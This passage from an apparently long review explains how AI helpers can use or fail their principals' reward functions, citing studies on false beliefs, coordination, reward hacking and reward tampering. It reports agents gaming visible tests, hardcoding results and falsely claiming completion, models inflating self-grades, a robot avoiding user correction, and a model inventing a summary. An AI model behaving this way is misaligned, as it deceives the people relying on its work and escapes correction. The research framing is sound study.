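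3. For each action that the human could take, find the probabilities for the helper's actions that maximise the average of Q₁, subject to the human's action being at least as good as every alternative according to Q₂. This is a linear programme.
4. Keep the best of these solutions.
5. Use it to compute both players' values for this step, then go back one step and repeat.

An invented example shows what steps 3 and 4 do. A car can take one of three lanes, and the driver can force it into the slow lane at a cost of 1. The driver exaggerates the danger of the faster lanes:

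| Lane the car picks | True value | Value according to the driver | What the driver does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | Overrides, expecting 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 |
| Middle | 8 | 5.5 | Accepts | 8 |
| Slow | 6 | 6 | Accepts | 6 |

A naive car picks the fast lane and ends up with 5. A car that adopts the driver's beliefs picks the slow lane and gets 6, because the driver doesn't have to override it. A car that knows what the driver believes picks the middle lane and gets 8.

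The car can do slightly better by choosing at random. The driver decides whether to override at the same moment as the car chooses, so the driver's decision can depend only on the car's probabilities. If the car takes the fast lane one time in seven and the middle lane otherwise, the driver's expected value for accepting is 5, which is just enough for the driver not to override. The true average value is then about 8.29.

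As one reviewer pointed out, the method doesn't guarantee how close it comes to the best policy. It also needs discrete states and actions that a computer can list, so it doesn't apply directly to continuous quantities such as steering angles and speeds.

### The highway and the shelter

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings where the human could override the helper but incurred a penalty for doing so. Both simulations ran for 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.95.

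In the highway setting, a car drives from A to B on a road whose faster lanes carry a higher risk of an accident. The human overestimates this risk, by a factor of 25 in the standard case, so wants to drive in a slower lane than is optimal. Rewards range from −10 to 10, and the cost parameter is 0.15. In the food-and-shelter setting, the players move around a 5 × 5 grid, collect food that appears in random places, and maintain a shelter that may otherwise collapse. The human overestimates the chance that things will go wrong, especially on diagonal moves. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and the cost of overriding is 0.1.

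The researchers compared three versions of the informed helper with the naive helper and with a helper that used the human's mistaken model to make its own decisions. All three informed versions did considerably better than both. The version that could choose its actions at random did slightly better than the other two.

When overriding carried only a small penalty, the naive helper did worse than the one that adopted the human's mistakes. As in the lane example, this is because the human overrides the naive helper and carries out the mistaken policy anyway, and both incur the penalty. A helper with the right reward function and model of the world can therefore do worse than one with a wrong model, if it assumes the human shares its model.

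As the penalty for overriding rose, the human overrode less and the results came closer to the joint optimum, except for the helper that had adopted the human's model. In the lane example, a penalty of 5 would be enough to make the driver accept the fast lane. Higher penalties help here only because the helper's model is assumed to be correct, so this result is not a good reason to make real cars hard to override.

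One reviewer called the experiments cursory, and another asked for tests with real data. The helper also knew exactly what the human believed, which no real helper does. It may not need such exact knowledge. *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports that a helper could be useful even if its beliefs about the human's model were inaccurate.

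### When a false belief looks like a preference

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Helper-AI Design*, a report on an internship that Dimitrakakis supervised, Duroselle (2017) considers how a helper could find out what the human believes. He begins with an example that shows why this would be useful.

There are two states, 0 and 1. Both players get a reward of 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0, and each can take action a or b. In the best joint plan, the helper always plays a, while the human plays a in state 0 and b in state 1. But the human wrongly believes that the helper's actions have no effect, and does the opposite, playing b in state 0 and a in state 1. The helper's best answer to this is to play b in both states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

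| Helper's policy | Value from state 0 | Value from state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that the human knows how the world works | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the human's real beliefs into account | 1.3 | 2.9 |

The uninformed helper that starts in state 0 never earns anything, although it knows the reward function perfectly.

Duroselle then asked whether a helper could use ordinary IRL to predict the human, by fitting a reward function as if the human had correct beliefs and unusual preferences. He allowed the reward to depend on the state, both players' actions and the next state, to give IRL as much freedom as possible. For a few helper policies, some reward function could explain how the human responded. But in every simulation, he could find a finite set of helper policies for which no reward function fitted all the responses.

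A strange preference therefore can't always explain behaviour that comes from a false belief. A helper might explain Ana's walks by supposing that she dislikes the library, when in fact she thinks it is closed. That explanation would fit her behaviour until the helper started doing something new, such as offering her a lift. For the same reason, if an inferred reward function stops fitting whenever the helper changes its behaviour, the designer should suspect that the principal has different beliefs about the world.

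If the reward function is known, the helper can estimate the human's transition model instead. When Duroselle gave the helper a short list of possible models that included the correct one, the helper usually picked it. But without such a list, he could start from one transition model and move step by step to quite different ones that led to almost exactly the same human behaviour across 100 random helper policies. More observations of the same kind wouldn't have distinguished these models.

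Ambiguity about beliefs resembles ambiguity about rewards but does less harm. If two sets of beliefs lead to the same response to everything the helper might do, the helper can plan with either. Two reward functions that explain the same behaviour, however, can call for opposite kinds of help. Duroselle concluded that a helper should aim to predict behaviour rather than recover the one true belief. His evidence comes from numerical searches in very small worlds, and it holds for a fixed reward function. Two sets of beliefs that lead to the same behaviour in one task may lead to different behaviour in another.

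### What Ana's walks show now

When the helper didn't know what Ana wanted, ten trips to the café made it 93.4% sure that she was a coffee person. Now that it has been given her reward function, it knows that she prefers books, so the same trips are evidence about whether she thinks the library is closed. A book person goes to the café with probability 0.953 if she thinks the library is closed and 0.731 if she knows it is open. If the helper starts with a probability of 0.5 that she thinks it is closed, ten trips raise this to 0.934.

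The helper can then work out whether correcting her would do any good. These are her average rewards per afternoon if the library is in fact open:

| | She thinks the library is closed | She knows it is open |
|---|---|---|
| She has to walk | 0.953 | 0.731 |
| The helper offers her a lift to the library | 1.269 | 1.731 |

If she has to walk, the café trip is worth 1 to her and the library trip is worth 0. Her false belief keeps her from a walk that isn't worth making, so telling her the truth lowers her average by 0.22. This calculation counts her trips to the library as errors. If she goes there for reasons that the helper can't see, she is better off knowing the truth.

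A lift spares Ana the walk, so the library trip is now worth 2. But if she thinks the library is closed, she expects nothing from the trip and accepts the lift only 26.9% of the time. If the helper first tells her that the library is open, she accepts 73.1% of the time, and the information is worth 0.46 to her. A helper without direct access would have to infer her tastes and beliefs together before making this comparison. A designer who wants the helper to always tell Ana the truth would have to add that as a rule or as part of the reward.

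The helper can still be wrong about why she goes to the café. Habit would explain ten trips even better than a false belief would, and a helper that hasn't considered habit may tell her news about the library that doesn't change where she goes. But this mistake won't lead it to start bringing her coffee.

### Landing a spacecraft with the wrong physics

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses known rewards to infer what people believe about how a system moves. Its method assumes that a person is Boltzmann-rational but plans with an internal transition model that may be wrong. The method first finds the internal model that best explains the person's actions in tasks with known reward functions, meaning the one that makes those actions most probable.

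Several internal models usually explain a person's actions equally well. If someone always steers towards the same target, one explanation is that they think every action leads there. Reddy and colleagues found two ways to rule out such models. One is to observe several tasks with different goals, since no single model of this kind fits them all. The other is to assume that any effect the person expects from an action is a real effect of one of the available actions. Both made the estimates more accurate in simulations.

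Once the program has the internal model, it can look at a person's action, work out where they expected it to take them, and choose the action that really leads there:

action = the a that minimises D( internal(s′ | s, a_person) ‖ real(s′ | s, a) )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions of the next state. This step doesn't use a reward function, so the program can help with tasks whose goals it hasn't been given. The program needed the known rewards only to learn the person's beliefs.

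Reddy and colleagues tried this with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites as the nine tasks. The players acted as if gravity were weaker than it was, and crashed often. The program found that their actions would have made sense in a slower version of the game. With its help, they landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. They also took 84 actions a minute, up from 18, because they could switch quickly between thrusters to steady the craft. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

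The study was small, and its internal models had at most seven adjustable numbers, but it provides direct evidence that known rewards make beliefs easier to infer. Reddy and colleagues say that their method could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that learning the right internal model then usually became too difficult. In a simulated grid world, a version of an earlier method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than their method.

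### Forgetful and inattentive principals

A person may also understand correctly how the world works but forget what they saw. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulate someone who has to look at an object in one room and then walk to whichever end of a corridor has the matching object. At each step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ. The person acts as well as the remaining memories allow.

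At θ = 0, the simulated person looks once and walks to the right end. At 0.4 they look for longer, at 0.7 they sometimes turn back to check again, and at 1 they guess without looking. An observer who didn't know the task might conclude that the person at 0.7 enjoys visiting the room with the object, but one who knows the task can treat the extra visits as evidence of a poor memory. Zhu and colleagues' program inferred θ from the person's actions, with an average error of 0.0087 after 100 steps. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, though similar values of θ, such as 0.4 and 0.6, were hard to tell apart at first.

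They then built a helper that knew where the goal was but not how forgetful the person was. It could do nothing, remind the person of what they had seen for a small penalty, or recommend a move for a larger one. The helper learned to leave people with θ up to 0.3 mostly alone. It gave more reminders and recommendations to people between 0.4 and 0.8. From 0.9 upwards it relied more on recommendations, since these people would forget a reminder almost at once. The helper had the same goal in every case, so these differences came from its estimate of the person's memory.

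Correct advice doesn't help a user who has stopped following it. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model an adviser that is always right and a user whose attention depends on how useful the advice has been. Each piece of advice the user didn't need reduces the probability that they will follow the next one by 30%. After five such pieces, a user who started with full attention follows advice only 17% of the time. Without help, the user gets every familiar task right but only 30% of unfamiliar ones. With advice they follow 17% of the time, their chance of getting an unfamiliar task right is about 42%.

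In one simulation of 100 decisions, familiar and unfamiliar periods alternated every 20 steps. Users made 85% of the decisions correctly with constant advice and 77% with none. With an adviser that planned ahead and gave no advice during familiar periods, they made 91% correctly. When Steyvers and Mayer varied the settings, the advantage of good timing was usually smaller. It disappeared if users made mistakes on 20% or 30% of the familiar tasks, because constant advice was then the best policy. Steyvers and Mayer haven't tested their assumptions about attention on people. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) develops algorithms for a similar adviser, which accounts for how often a person follows advice and gives it only in critical states.

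### Partners who share a goal but not a plan

So far the principal has had some false belief or weakness. But two players can also fail when both know the reward function and understand the world, because there may be several equally good ways to divide the work. For example, two people who meet in a corridor can pass equally well if both step to their left or both step to their right, so knowing the reward function doesn't help them choose.

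Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, and both get a reward of 20. The program and the human both know this reward. In a narrow kitchen the cooks block each other's way, and in another layout neither can finish a soup alone.

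Game-playing programs usually train by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. This works in competitive games like Go because an opponent's mistake can only help the program, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In a small example game from Carroll and colleagues, the program picks a branch, expecting its partner to choose the option worth 8. The partner chooses the other option on that branch, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

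Carroll and colleagues compared programs trained by self-play with a program trained alongside a model of human play. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, split the recordings into two sets, and used behaviour cloning to make a human model from each, one for training and one for testing. The self-play programs did very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the test model. The program trained for human partners did much better with the test model, although its own model of people was crude. It still did worse than a program trained with the test model itself, and Carroll and colleagues attributed this gap to errors in the training model. All these programs had the same reward function, so they differed only in how they predicted their partner's behaviour.

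Tests with real people showed the same pattern, but less strongly. A planner that relied completely on the cloned human model sometimes did much worse than one that expected its partner to play optimally, because the model's bad predictions left the players stuck.

Much of the later work prepares programs for partners they haven't met:

- *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens during training, and does better than existing methods with models of human players.
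- The program in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) works out what kind of teammate it has during the game and adjusts its play. It also worked with a range of real people.
- *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) counts collisions per delivery as a direct measure of failed coordination. Scores with people were generally lower than scores between programs, since some participants had little experience of the game.

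The newest results suggest that general ability solves much of this problem. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave language models the rules of a game and its shared reward, and asked them to write a program that would play well with partners it had never met. The models could test their programs only against copies of themselves. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs. These are average scores in two kitchens from Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game. In the second kitchen, the partners have to settle on a convention while they play:

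| Method | First kitchen, with itself | First kitchen, with another run | Second kitchen, with itself | Second kitchen, with another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | −55 | 145 | −81 |
| Fictitious co-play (trains with a pool of partners) | 64 | 46 | 35 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 137 | 161 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 | 134 | 174 | 172 |

The self-play row shows that sharing a reward function doesn't guarantee that two programs will work well together. Two programs with the same reward and training method, but different random starting points, went from 154 to −55 when they had to work together. The language models' programs lost almost nothing. Chirra and colleagues found similar results in Yokai, a cooperative card game that relies on memory. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 with partners from other runs, compared with 5.7 for pairs of people in a small sample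 of 25 games.

Partners from separate runs of the same model are still likely to reason similarly, and Chirra and colleagues call success with them necessary but not sufficient. Their test in Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other limited hints, came closer to play with human partners. They gave the models a written set of conventions that human players use, and the resulting programs worked better than earlier methods with a bot that follows those conventions. Agreeing on conventions in advance is an easy remedy that many designers could use, since it gives the helper information about its partner that the reward function can't provide.

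All these studies take the game's score as the shared goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The program has direct access to a reward function, but one that doesn't quite match the player's, and it has trained only with partners who pursue the score. It therefore ignores the player's moves towards the tomatoes and adds onions to the pot, which produces a mixed soup that is worth nothing.

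## Checking that the function supplied is what the principal wants

Direct access to a reward function helps only to the extent that the function matches the principal's own. The game's score did not match the goal of the player who wanted tomato soup.

Sometimes the function supplied is almost certainly what the principal wants. The rules of chess define a win, so a helper for someone who only wants to win needs no other objective. A researcher who simulates a principal can copy its reward function into the helper. This also works for any artificial principal that plans with a stored reward function, if someone can identify that function in the code. A few practical tasks have a complete test, which every good result passes and every bad one fails. If the principal only needs a list in alphabetical order, a short program can check the result exactly.

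In most other cases the helper gets a proxy reward, which someone wrote or trained hoping it would be close enough. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of recommendation systems that maximise how much people interact with content, and so promote polarising or addictive material. A more capable system is also better at exploiting the gap between the stated objective and the intended one, so better optimisation wouldn't help. He gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy leads to arbitrarily large losses for the principal. These losses occur when everything the principal cares about draws on the same resources, because the helper can then keep raising its score by taking resources from whatever the proxy leaves out.

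### Good scores and poor results

Language-model agents now provide many examples, because their users often give them a score to improve or a set of tests to pass. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven such agents to write programs that make predictions from a table of data. The agents could check their score on a public test as they worked, while the researchers kept a second test hidden. In one task, many rows came from the same source, such as a single device, and the same sources appeared in the training data and the public test. An agent could therefore look up a source's usual value instead of predicting it. The hidden test had only new sources, so this would not work there.

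Two language models judged the final solutions and on average classed 57.1% of them as reward hacking, which means raising a measured score in a way that defeats its purpose. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared sources and 16.3% on a task where the data contained no pattern and an honest agent had to report finding nothing.

In half of the runs, the instructions also warned against shortcuts of this kind. The warning reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and most of the drop came from one model, GPT-5.4. In the runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed at least 88% of the time that they had recognised the problem, for instance by naming the shortcut. The exact rates will date quickly because newer models have since come out, but the agents clearly had information about what their principal wanted and didn't act on it.

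A score can also be accurate but leave out the most important thing. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a library of components that other programmers could reuse. 222 tests measured how closely the result behaved like the original. The tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

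In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve, the agents could use the tests while they worked, and eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222. But in seven of the twelve, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page and left that part of the library unused or missing. One agent said it had finished when it had written a single 1,758-line file and no library. Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by disabling library code and rerunning the tests. In one run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed, whereas the same change broke 12 of them in a run where the page used the library.

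Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were legitimate and a correct library would pass them all. The score was still a proxy reward, since it didn't depend on whether the library did any of the work.

The gap between an agent's results on visible and hidden tests can grow with the size of the job. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) set agents 30 programming tasks, with visible tests that checked features one at a time and hidden tests that combined them. All the models did almost perfectly on the visible tests. The smallest gap among the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues count any gap as reward hacking, but some of it may be ordinary failure, because features are harder to combine than to build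 separately and weaker models had larger gaps. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, advises against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate.

When a designer can foresee a shortcut, removing it may work better than telling the agent not to use it. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that simple changes to the environment cut exploits by 87.7% without making the agents less successful at their tasks. The warning in *BAITBENCH* cut exploits by about 10%, although the tasks were different.

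Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, give a definition that makes clear what a designer has to measure. Let J_R(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the supplied function R, and J_R∗(π) the same total under the intended function R∗. A change from π to π′ is reward hacking if

J_R(π′) > J_R(π) and J_R∗(π′) < J_R∗(π)

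The designer can confirm only the first inequality with the supplied function. To check the second, the designer needs other evidence about R∗, such as results from a hidden test or feedback from a person who tries to use the library.

### When the helper can reach the reward signal

A reward function can be exactly right and still fail to guide a helper that learns from sampled rewards. The helper receives numbers from a sensor, a program or a person, and may find a way to change the numbers without changing what they are supposed to measure.

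Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models under different grading arrangements. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries and an outside measure supplied the reward, its reward and accuracy both ended at about 0.20. When its own grade was the reward, the reward rose to nearly 1 and accuracy was about 0.05. In a third arrangement, the model graded itself but the grade didn't affect its reward, and its grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55 instead of 0.92. Letting the model control its reward therefore made its grades much more inflated, but more than half of the inflation occurred without that control, so a designer shouldn't rely on the model's grades alone in either case.

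Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the incentive behind this. In their example, a robot is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area and leave rocks out of it. Two switches set the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 or −1. At the start they wrongly favour rocks, but a user corrects them if the robot comes by. What the robot does depends on how it evaluates its plans:

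| How the robot evaluates a plan | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will receive | Sets both switches to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present reward function, knowing that a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, as if that function would also guide its later actions | Leaves the switches alone, lets the user correct it, and collects diamonds |

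A helper with direct access can plan in either of the last two ways, because it applies its stored function to the states it predicts. It then has no reason to flip a switch that only changes future numbers. But the second robot protects its function even if the function is wrong, so a designer who wants to be able to correct mistakes should prefer the third. Everitt and colleagues' argument for the third robot assumes that its reward function doesn't directly affect the world, and that its rewards depend only on the state of the world. The first assumption could fail if, for example, other people can read the robot's reward function and use it to decide whether to cooperate with the robot.

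Opryshko and colleagues turned the same principle into a learning program. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the program simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores the two resulting policies using its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the program did about as well as one trained on the true reward. But it had to start with experience that contained no exploits, because its first estimates had to be roughly right. If the estimates are within ε of the truth for the policies it compares, the program never accepts an experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε.

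### When training produces a different goal

Training can go wrong even when the function is correct and the helper can't touch the signal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, a term that *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reserves for cases where the agent could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation but competently pursues another one.

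*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares this to the ambiguity in IRL. The coin and its position predicted the reward equally well during training, so the agent's rewards didn't determine which one it should pursue. Someone observing Ana's walks likewise can't tell whether she wants coffee or books.

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, deliberately produced the failure in language models. They trained the models on multiple-choice mathematics questions where the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but when the researchers put the answers in random positions, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some models, including the larger Qwen2.5 models, mostly kept solving the problems.

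Several models could still do the mathematics after this training. A language-model judge found that Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the right answer but the model chose a wrong one in 66% of cases. Under a stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, the figure was 19%. By either measure, the model often worked out the answer that the reward function favoured and then chose another, so a helper's ability to state its principal's goal is weak evidence that it will pursue that goal.

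Goals from early training can also survive later training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find one object in a maze and then, in many cases, a second. When the agents could choose between objects, the first goal still affected what many of them pursued. In about 90% of the pairs of objects held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. The scores come from a Boltzmann model of choice, so the method is close to IRL with the helper as the agent under observation. Because early goals can persist, anyone who wants to assist one of these agents shouldn't simply copy the reward function from its training code.

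A helper that plans directly with the supplied function avoids goal misgeneralisation, because it doesn't have to learn a goal from rewards. For other helpers, a designer can tell the failures apart by comparing the reported reward, the supplied function's value for what actually happened, and what the principal got:

| What went wrong | How it shows | Example with Ana |
|---|---|---|
| The function is wrong | The function gives a high value to results that the principal dislikes | The function favours coffee, and she is a book person |
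| The helper controls the signal | The reported reward is higher than the value that a protected copy of the function gives to the same events | She rates each delivery on a form, and the helper learns to fill in the form |
| Training produced another goal | The function gives high values in training and low ones in new situations, where the helper still acts competently | Her book was always on the left-hand shelf, so the helper brings whatever is on the left |

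More than one of these can happen at once. A protected copy of the function helps only with the last two, since a copy of a wrong function is also wrong.

### Treating a written function as evidence

If a designer may have written the wrong reward function, the helper can treat it as evidence about the right one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that people write a reward function with particular situations in mind and check that it works there. The function is therefore good evidence about what the designer wants in those situations, but weak evidence about what they want in others.

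They write the reward of a path ξ as w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists the path's features and w their weights. The designer has true weights w∗ but writes down proxy weights w̃ for a training environment M̃. The model assumes that a proxy is more likely if it leads to behaviour that is good by the true weights:

P(w̃ | w∗, M̃) ∝ exp(β w∗ · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average list of features that the robot would collect in M̃ if it planned with w̃. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives

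P(w∗ | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w∗) × exp(β w∗ · φ̃) / Z(w∗)

where Z(w∗) adds up the exponential term for every proxy that the designer might have written. Each of those terms requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations. One of them reduces the problem to ordinary IRL:

1. Plan in the training environment with the written function, and record the features of the resulting behaviour.
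2. Pretend that a person demonstrated this behaviour β times, and run maximum entropy IRL on these demonstrations.
3. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior.
4. In the new environment, give each state the lowest reward that any sampled function assigns to it, and choose the path with the highest total.

The last step needs a common reference point, because adding a constant to one of the functions could change which function gives the lowest reward, even though it wouldn't change which path is best under that function. The best choice in the tests was to use the average features of the training behaviour as the zero point, which makes the robot prefer paths like those it would have taken in training.

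They tested the method in a grid world where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The designer's training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot had no feature for lava. It received 50 numbers from each square, and their typical values differed by terrain. The designer fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, with values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

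A robot that took this function literally gave lava an arbitrary value and could drive into it. The robot that used inverse reward design ran into lava in fewer tests. Many reward functions would have produced the same behaviour on the training map, and the robot kept away from lava because some of them gave it a very low value. Both robots did worse when they first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because they could mistake lava for a target.

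The method also worked when two sensors gave matching readings on the training map but different readings for lava. The designer's function might rely on either sensor, so the robot went to a target that both recognised.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They used a simulated designer whose errors followed the model they assumed, and left tests with human designers for later. They also used only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops this restriction and requires only that the helper can do approximate Bayesian inference over the possible true rewards.

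A cautious helper still faces some of the ambiguity that direct access to the reward function was supposed to remove. Suppose Ana writes a note stating either hypothesis C or hypothesis B for a helper that will follow it exactly, and that β for her writing is 2.2. If the helper makes deliveries, a note stating C raises the probability that she prefers coffee from 0.5 to 0.9, because the wrong note would get her the wrong item. If the helper only walks her to the better place, the same note leaves the probability at 0.5, because either note would take her to the café and she has no reason to get the values of coffee and books right.

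A designer can reduce this ambiguity by writing a separate reward function for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats these functions as independent observations of one true reward and combines them. It reports that this is easier for the designer and leads to better performance than writing one function for all the environments.

### When Ana's note is wrong

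Suppose now that Ana leaves a delivery helper a note stating hypothesis C, but B is true. A helper that treats the note as final gives B a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise. It will bring her coffee every afternoon, no matter how often she walks to the library.

A helper that trusts the note at 0.9 also starts with coffee, but it can learn from her walks. A trip to the library has a probability of 0.047 under C and 0.269 under B:

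| What the helper has seen | Probability of B | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| The note | 0.10 | Coffee |
| The note and 1 trip to the library | 0.39 | Coffee |
| The note and 2 trips to the library | 0.78 | A book |

Ana will probably go to the café on some afternoons too, which slows the helper down. If B is true, it takes about eleven afternoons on average for her behaviour to outweigh the note. If the note is right, the helper brings the correct item from the first day, and the chance that she goes to the library on both of the next two afternoons is about 0.2%.

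To learn what Ana wants, the helper now depends on its model of how she acts, which it did not need when it had direct access to her reward function. If she is a coffee person who goes to the library to meet a friend, the helper will abandon a correct note. The weight it gives the note should therefore depend on whether Ana is more likely to have written the wrong thing or to act in a way the helper misunderstands.

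### Instructions as partial reward functions

Instructions to a language-model assistant usually leave out even more than Ana's note. Someone who asks for a summary of a report may be preparing for a meeting, drafting a proposal or joining a new project, and each calls for a different summary. People fill in such gaps from context. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to how a listener, told that some of the apples are red, infers that others aren't because the speaker would otherwise have said "all".

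When instructions leave something out, assistants don't always do what the principal would want. For one test in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave a model a set of tasks to complete from files, one of which was empty. They told the model in the prompt that a loose check would look only for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article was missing and invented a summary of it. The instructions didn't cover missing files, but few people would want an invented summary.

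Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that, across eight such settings, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the rate of this behaviour by 32% to 170% in four pairs of models. Explicit instructions not to exploit the setting reduced the behaviour substantially but didn't eliminate it. They worked better than the warning in *BAITBENCH*.

*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes that assistants keep a lasting record of their users' goals. The record would link each request to the larger goals behind it and change as those goals change. It would also separate goals the user has set or endorsed from goals the assistant has inferred, which would stay provisional until the user accepts them. For Ana, the record might contain "prefers coffee", in her own words, and "may prefer books", with the two library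 trips as the reason.

Keeping the two kinds apart is useful because neither is complete. Molinaro and colleagues cite a study in which people asked to list their objectives often left out some they later recognised as important. An assistant could suggest the missing objectives, but it can't see every priority or constraint that matters to the user. A detailed record of someone's aims at work also raises questions of privacy and monitoring. The proposal is recent, and Molinaro and colleagues present it as a research agenda and report no trial of a complete system.

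A fuller record would help an assistant that fails because it doesn't know the goal. It would have helped the agents that Ma and colleagues studied less, because their instructions asked for reusable components in every run. A more direct remedy for them would be a test that fails when the demonstration page works without the library.

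## Acting while the reward is still uncertain

Sometimes a principal needs help even though nobody can write down her reward function well enough to give it to the helper. The helper then has to learn the reward function while acting. Besides watching the principal, it can ask a question, hold back, or change the options she chooses from. If she knows that the helper is learning from her, she can also act in a way that makes her wishes clear.

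### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this situation as a game in which a human and a robot share one reward function but only the human knows it. They named it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and many later papers call it an assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a transition model T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)
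- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and θ. Both players see the state, but only the human sees θ. At every step, each player chooses an action and sees what the other did, and both get the same reward. The robot can base its choices on past states and actions but not on the rewards, so it can learn about θ only from the human's behaviour.

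In ordinary IRL, the human acts as if she were alone, and the robot is finished once it has estimated the reward function. In the assistance game, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the rules don't require either, because a robot that knows more about θ can get more reward for both of them.

To the robot, θ is a hidden part of the state. A decision problem with hidden parts is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. People usually solve one by keeping a probability distribution over the hidden part, called a belief, and planning as if the belief were part of the state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every assistance game reduces to a POMDP with one hidden state for each combination of a state and a θ. In their reduction, a coordinator picks the robot's action at each step and a rule that tells the human what to do for each θ. An optimal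 robot therefore needs to remember only the current state and its belief, not the whole history.

This makes the game much easier than team problems in which both players keep making private observations, but it can still be very hard. With four human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 4¹⁰ (about a million) rules at every step. The reduction also assumes that the players agree on a plan before the human learns θ, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality.

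### Why an expert should sometimes do worse

In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot starts by believing that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The human first makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.49 and the robot assumes that the human makes whatever is worth most to her right now:

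| The human makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

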